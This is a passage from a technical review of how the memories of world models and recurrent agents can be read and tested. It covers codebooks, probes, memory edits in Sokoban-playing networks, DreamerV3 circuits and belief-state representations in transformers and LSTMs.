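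Changing the codes also changed the network's predictions. At 500 random transitions, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the code for the current state with the code for another. The predictions moved most of the way towards those the network would make in the other state. When they used the codes for a state and the following digit, the predictions almost matched the target ones. This is stronger evidence than Zhang's pushes, because Tamkin and colleagues knew beforehand what the new predictions should be. They had to change the codes in several layers together, since changing one layer had a much smaller effect.

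The readable network paid for this with worse predictions. The table shows how often the sequences that each network generated followed the machine's rules.

| Location of codebooks | Codes active at a time (k) | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.77 |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.39 |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 1 | 63.65 |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 4 | 76.32 |
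| Attention and feed-forward layers | 16 | 91.53 |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 128 | 95.82 |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the network that scored 63.65%. Using more codes at a time restored the performance but made each internal vector a sum of up to 128 codes, which may be harder to read. Codebooks also weakened their largest language model, which had 410 million parameters. With codebooks on its attention layers and k = 8, it predicted the next word about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

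The task was also unusually suited to readable codes, because the machine has a definite list of states and the input contains the number of each one. To recognise state 40, the network only has to combine the last two digits. An agent at a locked door has to remember the key without such a reminder. The experiment therefore shows that a codebook can give one code to one situation, but not that it would do so for a fact the network has to remember for a long time.

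### Two studies from 2026

Codes can also be too coarse to be informative. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) added a codebook of eight entries to V-JEPA 2, a video model, without changing the model. He used 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. Only five of the eight codes were in use after training, and the same code was the most common for all five activities.

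Liu found statistically significant differences in the remaining codes. For example, code 5 was the main code in about 70% of the marching videos and in nearly all of the archery videos. But the codes carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about which of two activities a video showed, and telling two equally common activities apart takes 1 bit. Liu also concedes that his tests treat the 1,568 patches of each video as independent, although they show the same scene, so the reported p-values overstate the evidence.

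Liu argues that the shared code reflects physics common to all five activities, such as gravity and the way bodies move. Alternatively, eight codes may be too few to separate the activities. Liu plans to test larger codebooks, which could help decide between these explanations.

*LpWM* has no codebook, but its set of active (nonzero) features works as a discrete code. This set identified the agent's force-field zone with 94 to 99% accuracy. It still changed sharply at the zone boundaries when the researchers removed all visible signs of the zones, so the model must have learned the zones from how the agent moved. But a person still needs a probe to read the zone. In models with 384 features, more than a hundred were active at a time, and the study gives no meaning for individual features.

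The results were less clear when a robot arm moved a cube. Changes in the set of active features had a correlation of 0.87 with the arm's movement but only 0.05 with the gripper touching the cube, which is the event a person would want them to mark. Having features that switch off was therefore not enough to make the code follow events a person would name. Adding a penalty for changing the set between neighbouring frames lowered the correlation with movement to 0.40 and raised the correlation with contact to 0.61, with no loss of planning success.

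### What carries over to a gated memory?

IRIS's encoder processes one image at a time, so its codes describe only the current frame. If the image at the locked door is the same with and without the key, the codes are the same too. Information about the key must then reach the prediction through the transformer, which has access to earlier codes. Most of the models discussed here have no gated memory. Dreamer does, but none of these studies examined its codes.

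Eaton and colleagues' explanation still applies to Dreamer, because Dreamer also learns by reconstructing whole images. A GRU's memory is even less likely to separate facts, since each new number can depend on every old one. The cube experiment suggests that penalizing changes to the memory, as GateL0RD and THICK do, helps a reader more than using a finite list of values.

Dreamer's categorical code could still help people read its gated memory, because the encoder computes the code from both the image and the memory h. A researcher could give the encoder the same image of a locked door twice, once with the memory from an episode in which the agent took the key and once with the memory from an episode in which it didn't. Any difference in the 1,024 class probabilities would come from h. If the probabilities of the same few classes changed in new episodes, but not when the agent had picked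 up a lamp instead of the key, a person could read those classes as a trace of the key.

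## Does the network use its memory in the way we read it?

A person can translate a memory correctly and still be wrong about how the network uses it. The network may store a fact that none of its later calculations use, or it may use the fact but get it from somewhere else. In the earlier four-number example, the model based its prediction at the door on m₂ and m₄, so changing m₁ had almost no effect.

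*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* describes a case in which an agent did not act on stored knowledge. Agents with a world model learned four small grid tasks in turn, the first of which required a key to open a door. With ordinary replay of old experience, none of three training runs retained all four skills. Yet the world model still held what it had learned about the old tasks, including their rewards. In all three runs, the part of the agent that chooses actions recovered a lost skill by imitating episodes that the world model had generated and scored, with the world model frozen and no new experience. Someone who read only the world model would have found this knowledge and wrongly expected the agent to earn the reward. The knowledge was in the trained weights rather than the memory state, but an agent can also fail to act on what its memory state holds.

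### Writing a key into the memory

To find out whether a network uses a code as described, a researcher can write the code into a memory that has no reason to contain it. For the key, the experiment could go like this:

1. Collect pairs of episodes that reach the same door at the same step, one with the key and one without.
2. Subtract the memory without the key from the memory with it, and average the differences. Call the result k.
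3. In a new episode where the agent never saw a key, replace the memory h with h + k shortly before the door.
4. Let the model continue, and record both its prediction for the door and the agent's next actions.

If k is the code for "key held", the predicted chance of the door opening should rise sharply, and the agent should head for the door. These are separate results, since a world model may predict that the door will open while the agent walks past it. Subtracting k in episodes where the agent does have the key should have the opposite effects.

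Copying the whole memory from an episode with the key would be easier, but it would show only that the record of the key is somewhere in the memory. A narrow edit tests a particular reading of the memory. In Dreamer, the researcher also has to edit h before the encoder samples z, because the agent uses both, and z may otherwise still reflect that the key is missing.

An edit can produce a memory that never occurs in normal running. Each number in a GRU's memory stays between −1 and 1, because every update averages the old number with the output of a tanh function. If a number is 0.9 and k adds 0.8, the result is 1.7, which the network has never processed. Even when every number is within range, the combination may be new, such as "has the key" together with "has never been in the storeroom". Any odd behaviour that follows could be caused by the unusual state instead of the meaning of the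 code.

An edit to the memory can change the agent's behavior as predicted even if we have misread the memory. If the agent has only two ways to go, a disturbance that turns it away from one will often send it the other way. The researcher therefore needs to repeat the test with random vectors of the same length, and with the code for another object, such as the lamp. If the edit fails, we may still have read the memory correctly, because the network may have a second record of the fact or may overwrite the edit at the next step.

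### Planned moves in a Sokoban agent

The most thorough experiments of this kind on a gated memory used Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network is a convolutional LSTM, whose memory has the same layout as the board. The network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square, and updates these numbers three times before each move. A channel is one of a layer's 32 numbers, taken across all squares.

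The agent learned by trial and error without an explicit world model, so its training did not require it to predict the next observation. It also sees the whole board at every step, so there is no hidden factor like the key for its memory to record. Most of what researchers found in its memory was about the future.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes read only the 32 numbers at that square in one layer of the LSTM's cell, and they did far better than probes that read the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

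The researchers then tried to change those routes. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. At each square of the short route they added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the right direction. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

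| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors of similar length worked about 30% of the time in most columns, and some worked far better than others, so 56.2% is weaker evidence than it would seem on its own. The levels were also simple, and the 200 of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs. Bush and colleagues had to repeat the "never" edits at every step.

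### A fact that probes can read but edits can't change

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar network that they had trained themselves. They used difficult standard levels, and edited the memory with

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector, h·p is the probe's current reading, and α is the reading the researchers want. The formula makes the smallest change to h that produces a reading of α. If h = (1, 0.5) and p = (3, 4), the reading is 5. To raise it to 30, the formula adds (3, 4) to h, which gives (4, 4.5).

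The table compares how well each probe predicted a fact with how often an edit based on that probe changed the agent's behaviour as intended. F1 ranges from 0 to 100. In the last column, an edit counts as successful if at least one of the possible alternatives worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
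| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for boxes predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead, and edits made with it often worked. The probe for the next box also predicted fairly well, but edits made with it almost never worked. Someone who judged by prediction alone would have concluded that both facts were part of the plan that drives the agent.

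Weak edits had no effect, while strong ones made the agent act at random. The network usually resisted pushes that would have trapped a box, and when the editing stopped, the agent generally formed a better plan and followed it. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that their edits failed because they changed only the square under the box, target or agent, and the rest of the memory contradicted them. A false record of a key might last longer, because the agent can work out a new plan from the visible board but can't see whether it picked up a key earlier.

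The box probe also helps explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The plan was unusually poor at the start of these circles, with an F1 of 51.1 against 68.1 at comparable moments, and it improved faster during them. Giving the network six extra rounds of computation at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent was apparently using the circles to finish its plan.

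### Naming the channels

A year later, part of the same group inspected all 96 channels of the LSTM's output directly instead of using probes, and assigned a meaning to most of them (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

To check the labels, they edited channels at 10,000 moments and counted how often they could make the agent take some other chosen action.

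| Channels | Number | Edits that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 20 | 86.3 |
| Direction of the agent | 10 | 53.2 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9 |
| Next action, copied to all squares | 4 | 99.7 |
| Several directions combined | 29 | – |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | – |
| No clear meaning | 21 | – |

The 99.7% is the highest figure but the weakest evidence about the plan. Those four channels feed the final layers that choose the action, so changing them is close to changing the output. The box channels give better evidence, and their 86.3% is only slightly above the 82.5% that the old probe reached on hard levels.

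For the agent's direction, the new edits worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier ones. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probe had also given weight to channels that merely tended to be active at the same time. They add that the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that they did not filter for this. So the low 2024 figure was partly due to the edit, and one failed attempt to use a reading isn't enough reason to discard it.

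They also tested whether the network relies on the planning channels as memory. They erased only a channel's previous value and let the network recompute the channel from its other information. This removed the old plan but kept the activity close to normal, whereas setting the channel to zero would have put the network in a state it had never been in. Erasing the 59 planning channels, which represent box, agent and combined directions, reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the planning channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't due to the larger number of channels.

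A related test shows how easily one can be right about what a network remembers but wrong about how it carries that information forward. Most of what this network carries forward evidently doesn't depend on the LSTM's cell, although many people would look for long-term memory there because the gates protect it. When the cell's old contents were replaced with an average at the start of each step, the network solved only 21% fewer levels. Doing the same to the LSTM's output left it unable to solve any, though some of that failure may come from the unnatural state this creates.

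### How the network builds a plan

Because the labels belong to individual channels, the researchers could trace how the weights build a plan. Suppose a box is on square 2 of an empty row and its target is on square 6. The first weights mark "box right" beside the box and beside the target. At each update, small sets of weights called kernels copy the mark to a neighbouring square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. This continues until squares 2 to 5 are marked. In effect, the kernels encode where each move leads, which is part of what a world model must learn.

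If a path runs into a wall, the network puts a negative value there, and the same kernels carry that value backward, erasing the path. When two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the network settles on the stronger route. If a later push uses the same square in another direction, the network stores it in separate long-term channels until the first push is over.

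Taufeeque and colleagues also intervened on these steps, turning the negative values positive when the network was about to weaken a path. The path then survived 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels, perhaps because negative values have other uses there.

In one constructed level, the researchers wrote two paths into the starting memory, one 13 moves long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. They conclude that the network favours the plan it can finish first, which is usually but not necessarily the shortest. This is close to writing a key into the memory of a network that never saw one, but the result comes from a single level.

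The account also led to a successful prediction. On boards much larger than those used in training, planned paths faded before they reached their targets. If the kernels sustain the path, stronger kernels should sustain a longer one. The original network could solve zig-zag levels up to 15 squares wide. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 squares, though larger factors made the network brittle.

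The group found similar channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random seeds, so what they had described was not an accident of one training run. The work also revises their tentative 2024 conclusion that the network did not search among plans, which they had drawn after a probe failed to find a value attached to each plan.

The description is still incomplete. Of the 96 channels, 21 have no clear meaning. A simple model based on the board and the agent's later moves predicted the box channels with a correlation of 0.66, which accounts for about 44% of their variation. The researchers regard this as a lower limit. They can't explain how the network decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan.

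The architecture also made the LSTM's memory much easier to read. On a board of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, the LSTM's output has 9,600 numbers, but one label covers the same channel on all 100 squares, so 96 labels are enough. The GRU in Dreamer doesn't arrange its numbers by square, so each of its 8,192 numbers could need its own label.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, comes closest to addressing this question for a gated world model. It looks for circuits, small parts of a network that are enough to produce a behaviour. According to the abstract, DreamerV3 uses sparse memory representations and small circuits to store information and act on it. The smallest circuits kept full performance on the task with 0.16% of the original parameters.

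Sobotka extracted the circuits with a differentiable method, in which training determines what to keep. Such methods usually multiply each parameter by a mask value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these values to preserve performance, while a penalty pushes as many as possible to 0. Rounding the values then determines which parameters are kept and which are removed.

Searching for a mask that keeps only one parameter in 625 is itself a kind of training, so it can find a combination of weights that works but that the full network did not rely on. Sobotka also found that masks from these circuits improved models that had not finished training, so a mask can add ability that the model did not show before. One could test whether the full network relies on the circuit by removing it and keeping everything else. If the agent still remembered, the network would have another way to do so.

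Sobotka also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%. These edits used gradients to find whatever change to the model produced the desired behaviour, rather than writing a code with a known meaning into the memory state. This method can work even if nobody knows what the memory held, so the success rate is evidence that the circuits control behaviour, but not that a person has translated the memory correctly.

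The abstract doesn't specify the task, what counts as a successful edit or how many memory numbers count as sparse, and all three affect what the figures mean. For example, a tiny circuit would be surprising if the task required remembering a long list of collected items, but not if it only required remembering which of two doors to take, which needs a single bit.

### Is a small circuit a readable one?

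In the 200-million-parameter version of DreamerV3, 0.16% would still be 320,000 parameters. That is about a quarter of the whole Sokoban network, which has 1.29 million parameters and which several studies have only partly explained.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models trained to have few connections, calling the size of a circuit "only a proxy for interpretability". To find out whether people could understand such circuits, the researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each. They removed leftover parts by hand, described what the remaining parts did, and tested the descriptions by changing internal values. They found that the circuit for counting brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text. From this they inferred that a long text would dilute the signal, and they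 used that to construct an input that the model got wrong.

A person learned something from that circuit that they could not have learned from its size. Compression can even make a memory harder to read, as it did in the smallest GRUs, which used onion codes.

### Which readings have passed this test?

Interventions have supported several readings of gated memory, including those of the sentiment unit and the two number units in language models, the onion codes of small GRUs, and the Sokoban channels. Only the Sokoban network controlled an agent, and none of these networks is a world model.

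The two world models that Zhang edited have no gated memory, and most tests of recurrent world models only decode the memory. For example, *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) trained probes to recover wall layouts and object positions from the memories of several models, including a GRU. All the models beat a baseline without memory, but only barely for the walls of the larger maze. For walls, always giving the same answer was right about 80% of the time.

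Nobody appears to have written a chosen value into GateL0RD's memory or THICK's context to test what it means. GateL0RD would be the easier place to start, because an edited number would stay unchanged until its gate next opened. In THICK, an edit could fail to have the expected effect even if we read the context correctly, because the GRU beside the context may hold a copy of the same information.

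## Which memories have no short human description?

A memory can be hard to read because training organised it badly, or because what it holds has no short description. For example, a belief state, the ideal memory when some facts are hidden, is a set of probabilities, and shortening it to a list of facts often makes predictions worse.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write the standard rule for updating a belief. In the discrete case it is

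b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of hidden state s, T is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and O is the chance of observing o′ in s′. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a door is locked or unlocked with equal probability and never changes. At each step a faulty light shows "locked" or "unlocked", and it is right 80% of the time. Each "locked" signal multiplies the odds that the door is locked by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which adds 1.386 to their natural logarithm. Each "unlocked" signal subtracts 1.386. The exact belief therefore depends only on the number of "locked" signals minus the number of "unlocked" signals. After n signals this difference has n + 1 possible values, so the number of possible beliefs keeps growing.

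A person might prefer a machine with five named states, which counts the difference but stops at 2 in either direction.

| Counter | Probability that the door is locked | Name |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | Almost certainly unlocked |
| −1 | 0.20 | Probably unlocked |
| 0 | 0.50 | No idea |
| 1 | 0.80 | Probably locked |
| 2 | 0.94 | Almost certainly locked |

After three "locked" signals the counter is at 2, because the third signal had no effect. Three "unlocked" signals then bring it down to −1. The evidence is evenly balanced, so the true probability is 0.5, but the machine gives 0.2.

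This loss never goes away. The five-state machine's best guess about the door stays wrong about 3.8% of the time, while the best guess from the full count eventually becomes right almost every time. The machine's state labels also become inaccurate, because the counter discards evidence at its ends. In the long run, the door is locked about 94% of the time when the machine is in the state labelled 0.80. Eleven states would cut the error to about 0.06%, so the memory can be readable here with little loss of accuracy. The loss was much larger in Breakout, where quantising the memory reduced the agent's score by almost half.

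The exact belief is harder to describe if the lock can change. Suppose it has a 10% chance of switching between signals. Recent signals then count for more, so "locked" followed by "unlocked" leaves a 0.42 probability that it is locked, while the reverse order leaves 0.58. Six signals can arrive in 64 sequences and leave up to 64 different beliefs, compared with seven for the fixed lock, so "two more 'locked' signals than 'unlocked'" no longer describes what the memory holds. The belief also changes at almost every step, so it fits GateL0RD's penalty on memory changes as poorly as a continuously changing velocity does.

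Summarising a belief by its average can be misleading too. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a task where an agent must identify a hidden integer from 1 to 50. The first observation shows whether the integer is odd or even, so the exact belief rules out every second integer. Late in an episode, rounding the belief's average produces one of these impossible integers in about a fifth of steps. The most probable integer is right 88% of the time.

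### Do trained networks hold belief states?

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs inside transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. One source of symbols, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits A, B or C. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The possible beliefs form a fractal with infinitely many points, so no list of names could cover them all.

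The researchers computed the exact belief after each sequence and fitted a linear map to it from the transformer's 64-number internal vector. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on only 20% of the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the mapped vectors collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

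A second source repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both. There are 36 possible beliefs about its state, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that would matter only for later symbols. Similarly, an agent far from a locked door needs to remember whether it has the key, even though its next image will look the same either way.

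Shai and colleagues cite a proof that a recurrent network can predict as well as possible only if its memory contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. The proof doesn't require this information to be readable by a linear map. A transformer built by hand solves the second task without representing the beliefs linearly. The 2024 experiments did not test whether the network uses the represented beliefs to compute new ones.

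Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) extended the test to LSTMs, GRUs and ungated recurrent networks in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They fitted a linear map from all layers to the exact beliefs, then compared the angles between pairs of mapped vectors with the angles between the corresponding beliefs. They also tried to map the networks to the beliefs of a simpler model that uses only the last three symbols. The table gives R² for these comparisons for LSTMs and transformers.

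| Process | Smallest exact description | Exact beliefs | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Three hidden states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | One quantum bit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Three numbers, with no finite ordinary or quantum model | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Untrained networks fitted poorly, so training had produced the match. Riechers and colleagues describe the geometry as universal across the four kinds of network.

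Bloch Walk gives an especially clear example of a memory with no short description in words. Its symbols come from an ordinary random process that an ordinary computer can run, but no model with a finite number of hidden states can generate them. A belief about the process is a point in a disc, and the point's two coordinates are not the probabilities of any fixed set of alternatives. A person could plot the point and calculate predictions from it, but couldn't complete the sentence "the network is 70% sure that...". Riechers and colleagues expect large trained models to use similar compression, although they tested only small artificial processes.

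A good linear fit can also overstate how well a network tracks beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text that another language model wrote while being steered between eight hidden states. A linear map could read the trained model's beliefs about the current state, which were a noisier version of the ideal ones. But the map's R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the eight states just as much without learning how one leads to another, so much of the fit came from recognising the current state.

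*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used stricter comparisons on Qwen3.5-9B, an existing language model given the artificial sequences in its prompt. The model's internal vectors contained more information about the beliefs than the last few symbols did. They also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-symbol probabilities did on every process except Mess3.

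*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about a fixed hidden fact but fail to track one that changes. This seems to contradict the results on Mess3, whose hidden state also changes, but the difference in training probably explains it. Riechers and colleagues trained each network on one process, so it could learn the update rule in its weights. Agarwal and colleagues created a new process for every sequence and described its rules at the start, so the network had to read the rules and then apply them. A world model trained on a single game is closer to the setup used by Riechers and colleagues.

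Agarwal and colleagues also tested recall. Each network saw 16 pairs of symbols and then had to complete a pair when given its first symbol. Transformers were right every time, while LSTMs were right 0.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. If an agent had to remember which of 16 keys opened which door, an LSTM might never store the pairs in a usable form, in which case a reader would not find them.

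A recurrent memory may also be too small to hold a complicated belief. *Bayesian Filtering in Physical Systems via Test-time Trained Flow Matching* (2026) compares a GRU with a system that stores its belief in network weights, which it updates while running. The GRU did worse on a complex two-dimensional belief, and the paper concludes that a memory of fixed size cannot hold the full distribution. One comparison can't establish that, particularly since the weights are also a finite list of numbers.

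### Ten named facts or 1,024 states

The length of a description depends on its form as well as on the memory. If ten yes-or-no facts can occur in any combination, a list of the ten facts can replace a list of 1,024 machine states. A full belief about those facts needs 1,023 probabilities, one for each combination except the last, which follows from the others. If the facts are statistically independent, ten probabilities are enough.

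Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give a condition under which such a factored description loses nothing. The beliefs about the facts must start out independent, and each new observation must allow a separate update for each fact. In their notation, the matrix that updates the whole belief after observation x is a product with one part per factor:

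T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾

The facts may still affect one another through what the agent observes. For example, a second door might be more likely to lock after the agent sees the first one open. Once the agent has seen the first door open, it can update its belief about each door separately.

Other observations break the condition. Suppose two doors each have a 50% chance of being locked, and a panel then shows that exactly one is locked. Each door still has a 50% chance of being locked. A list of those two numbers implies a 25% chance that both are locked, although this is now impossible. If the agent finds the first door locked, it should conclude that the second is unlocked, but it can't infer this from the list.

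A person can fix this description by adding "exactly one is locked". So when facts interact, a list of separate facts is not enough, but a short description may still exist. With ten doors and many partial clues, there may be no short addition that works, and an exact description could need all 1,023 probabilities.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers tend to learn the factored form. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single symbols, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. A full joint belief varies in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's internal vectors, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Larger transformers also tended to use the factored form, even though they had room for the full joint belief.

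The transformer still settled close to the factored form when factoring reduced accuracy. In this test, random symbols replaced 20% of the original ones, which made the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. With more noise, transformers first learned roughly 10 dimensions and only later added others that improved their predictions. A trained memory may therefore have a short description partly because it leaves out some connections between facts.

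Recurrent networks factored less cleanly. Linear maps could recover all five beliefs from every LSTM and ungated network tested, and the variation looked more factored than joint. Small ungated networks closely matched the 10-dimensional prediction. In larger ungated networks, and in LSTMs even at smaller sizes, the variation spread more gradually over many dimensions.

Even when a memory is factored, its parts aren't labeled. To find the part for one process, the researchers varied that process while keeping the other four fixed, so they had to know the processes beforehand. In a game, they could find the part for the key by comparing pairs of episodes with and without it.

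### Does "70% sure the door is locked" count as readable?

There is a good case that "the door is 70% likely to be locked" counts as a short human description. It is short and concerns a named fact, and a researcher can test it. In 1,000 new moments with this reading, the door should be locked in about 700. Changing the reading inside the memory should also change the model's prediction for the door by the expected amount. If the model is uncertain, a plain "locked" would be a less accurate translation. *Belief Memory* (2026) similarly criticizes memory systems for language-model agents because they turn noisy observations into settled conclusions and lose the uncertainty.

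A single moment can't show that a reading of 70% is wrong, and even a useless reading can pass the test over 1,000 moments. If 70% of all doors are locked, a number that is always 0.7 will match the average perfectly but give no information about any particular door. Researchers should therefore also check whether the readings predict individual doors better than the average does, and compare the readings with the exact belief where they can compute it.

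A probability about one named fact should count as readable if it passes these checks. But a table of 1,023 joint probabilities should not, even if all of them are correct, because a person couldn't use it to anticipate the model's predictions.

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a recurrent network whose memory separates the agent's estimate, μ, from its uncertainty, Σ. A reader can then tell which numbers represent confidence, but the update equations don't determine what each estimate is about. An average and a spread would also describe the odd-or-even belief badly, because they can't show that every second integer is impossible.

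### What must a memory contain?

Whether a description leaves something out depends on what the memory is for. Kim argues that a state sufficient for prediction may be insufficient for control. If two hidden situations produce the same future images but different rewards, a model that only predicts images can do so without distinguishing the situations. Kim also argues that a state is better when it keeps what its purpose requires, even if it preserves less information overall.

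Lambrechts and colleagues observed this selection in recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs, that learned to estimate future reward in mazes and simulated mountain hikes. During training, the networks' memories came to share more information with beliefs about variables that mattered for the best actions, and less with beliefs about irrelevant ones. Networks whose memories shared more information with the beliefs also tended to earn more reward. However, the study measured mutual information, which counts any statistical dependence, so a high value doesn't mean that a person or a linear probe could read the belief.

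*Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines when accurate predictions prove that a state contains enough information to make them. If the model must predict from the state alone, two histories that require different predictions cannot share one state without causing errors. A model that can also look at the history directly can predict perfectly while its state stays constant and empty.

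Dreamer meets the first condition because it predicts from h and z alone. THICK's context does not meet it in the main prediction path, which also uses the GRU memory, so good predictions from the whole model don't show that the context holds any of the information needed. Even a state that must contain the necessary information can store it in a form that nobody can read.

Gao and colleagues address that problem by having a language model write the state as a list of facts. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises repeated facts. It also rewards facts whose removal makes the predictions worse, which resembles the coverage and use tests. In two text-based simulators, the method kept its accuracy for the next observation and improved the quality of the states by up to 57% and longer forecasts by up to 98%. The main experiments restricted the model to the simulators' own vocabulary,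 so the designers had supplied the names that a reader of a GRU would have to discover.

Such a list can also hide uncertainty. Accurate predictions prove that a state is sufficient when each history leads to one state, but this model samples its lists. After an attempt to pick up a key in poor light, it could write "has the key" 80% of the time and "does not have the key" otherwise. Its predictions for the door would be right on average, but no single list would contain the 80% figure. To find out how sure the model was, a person would have to sample many lists from the same history and count how many included "has the key".
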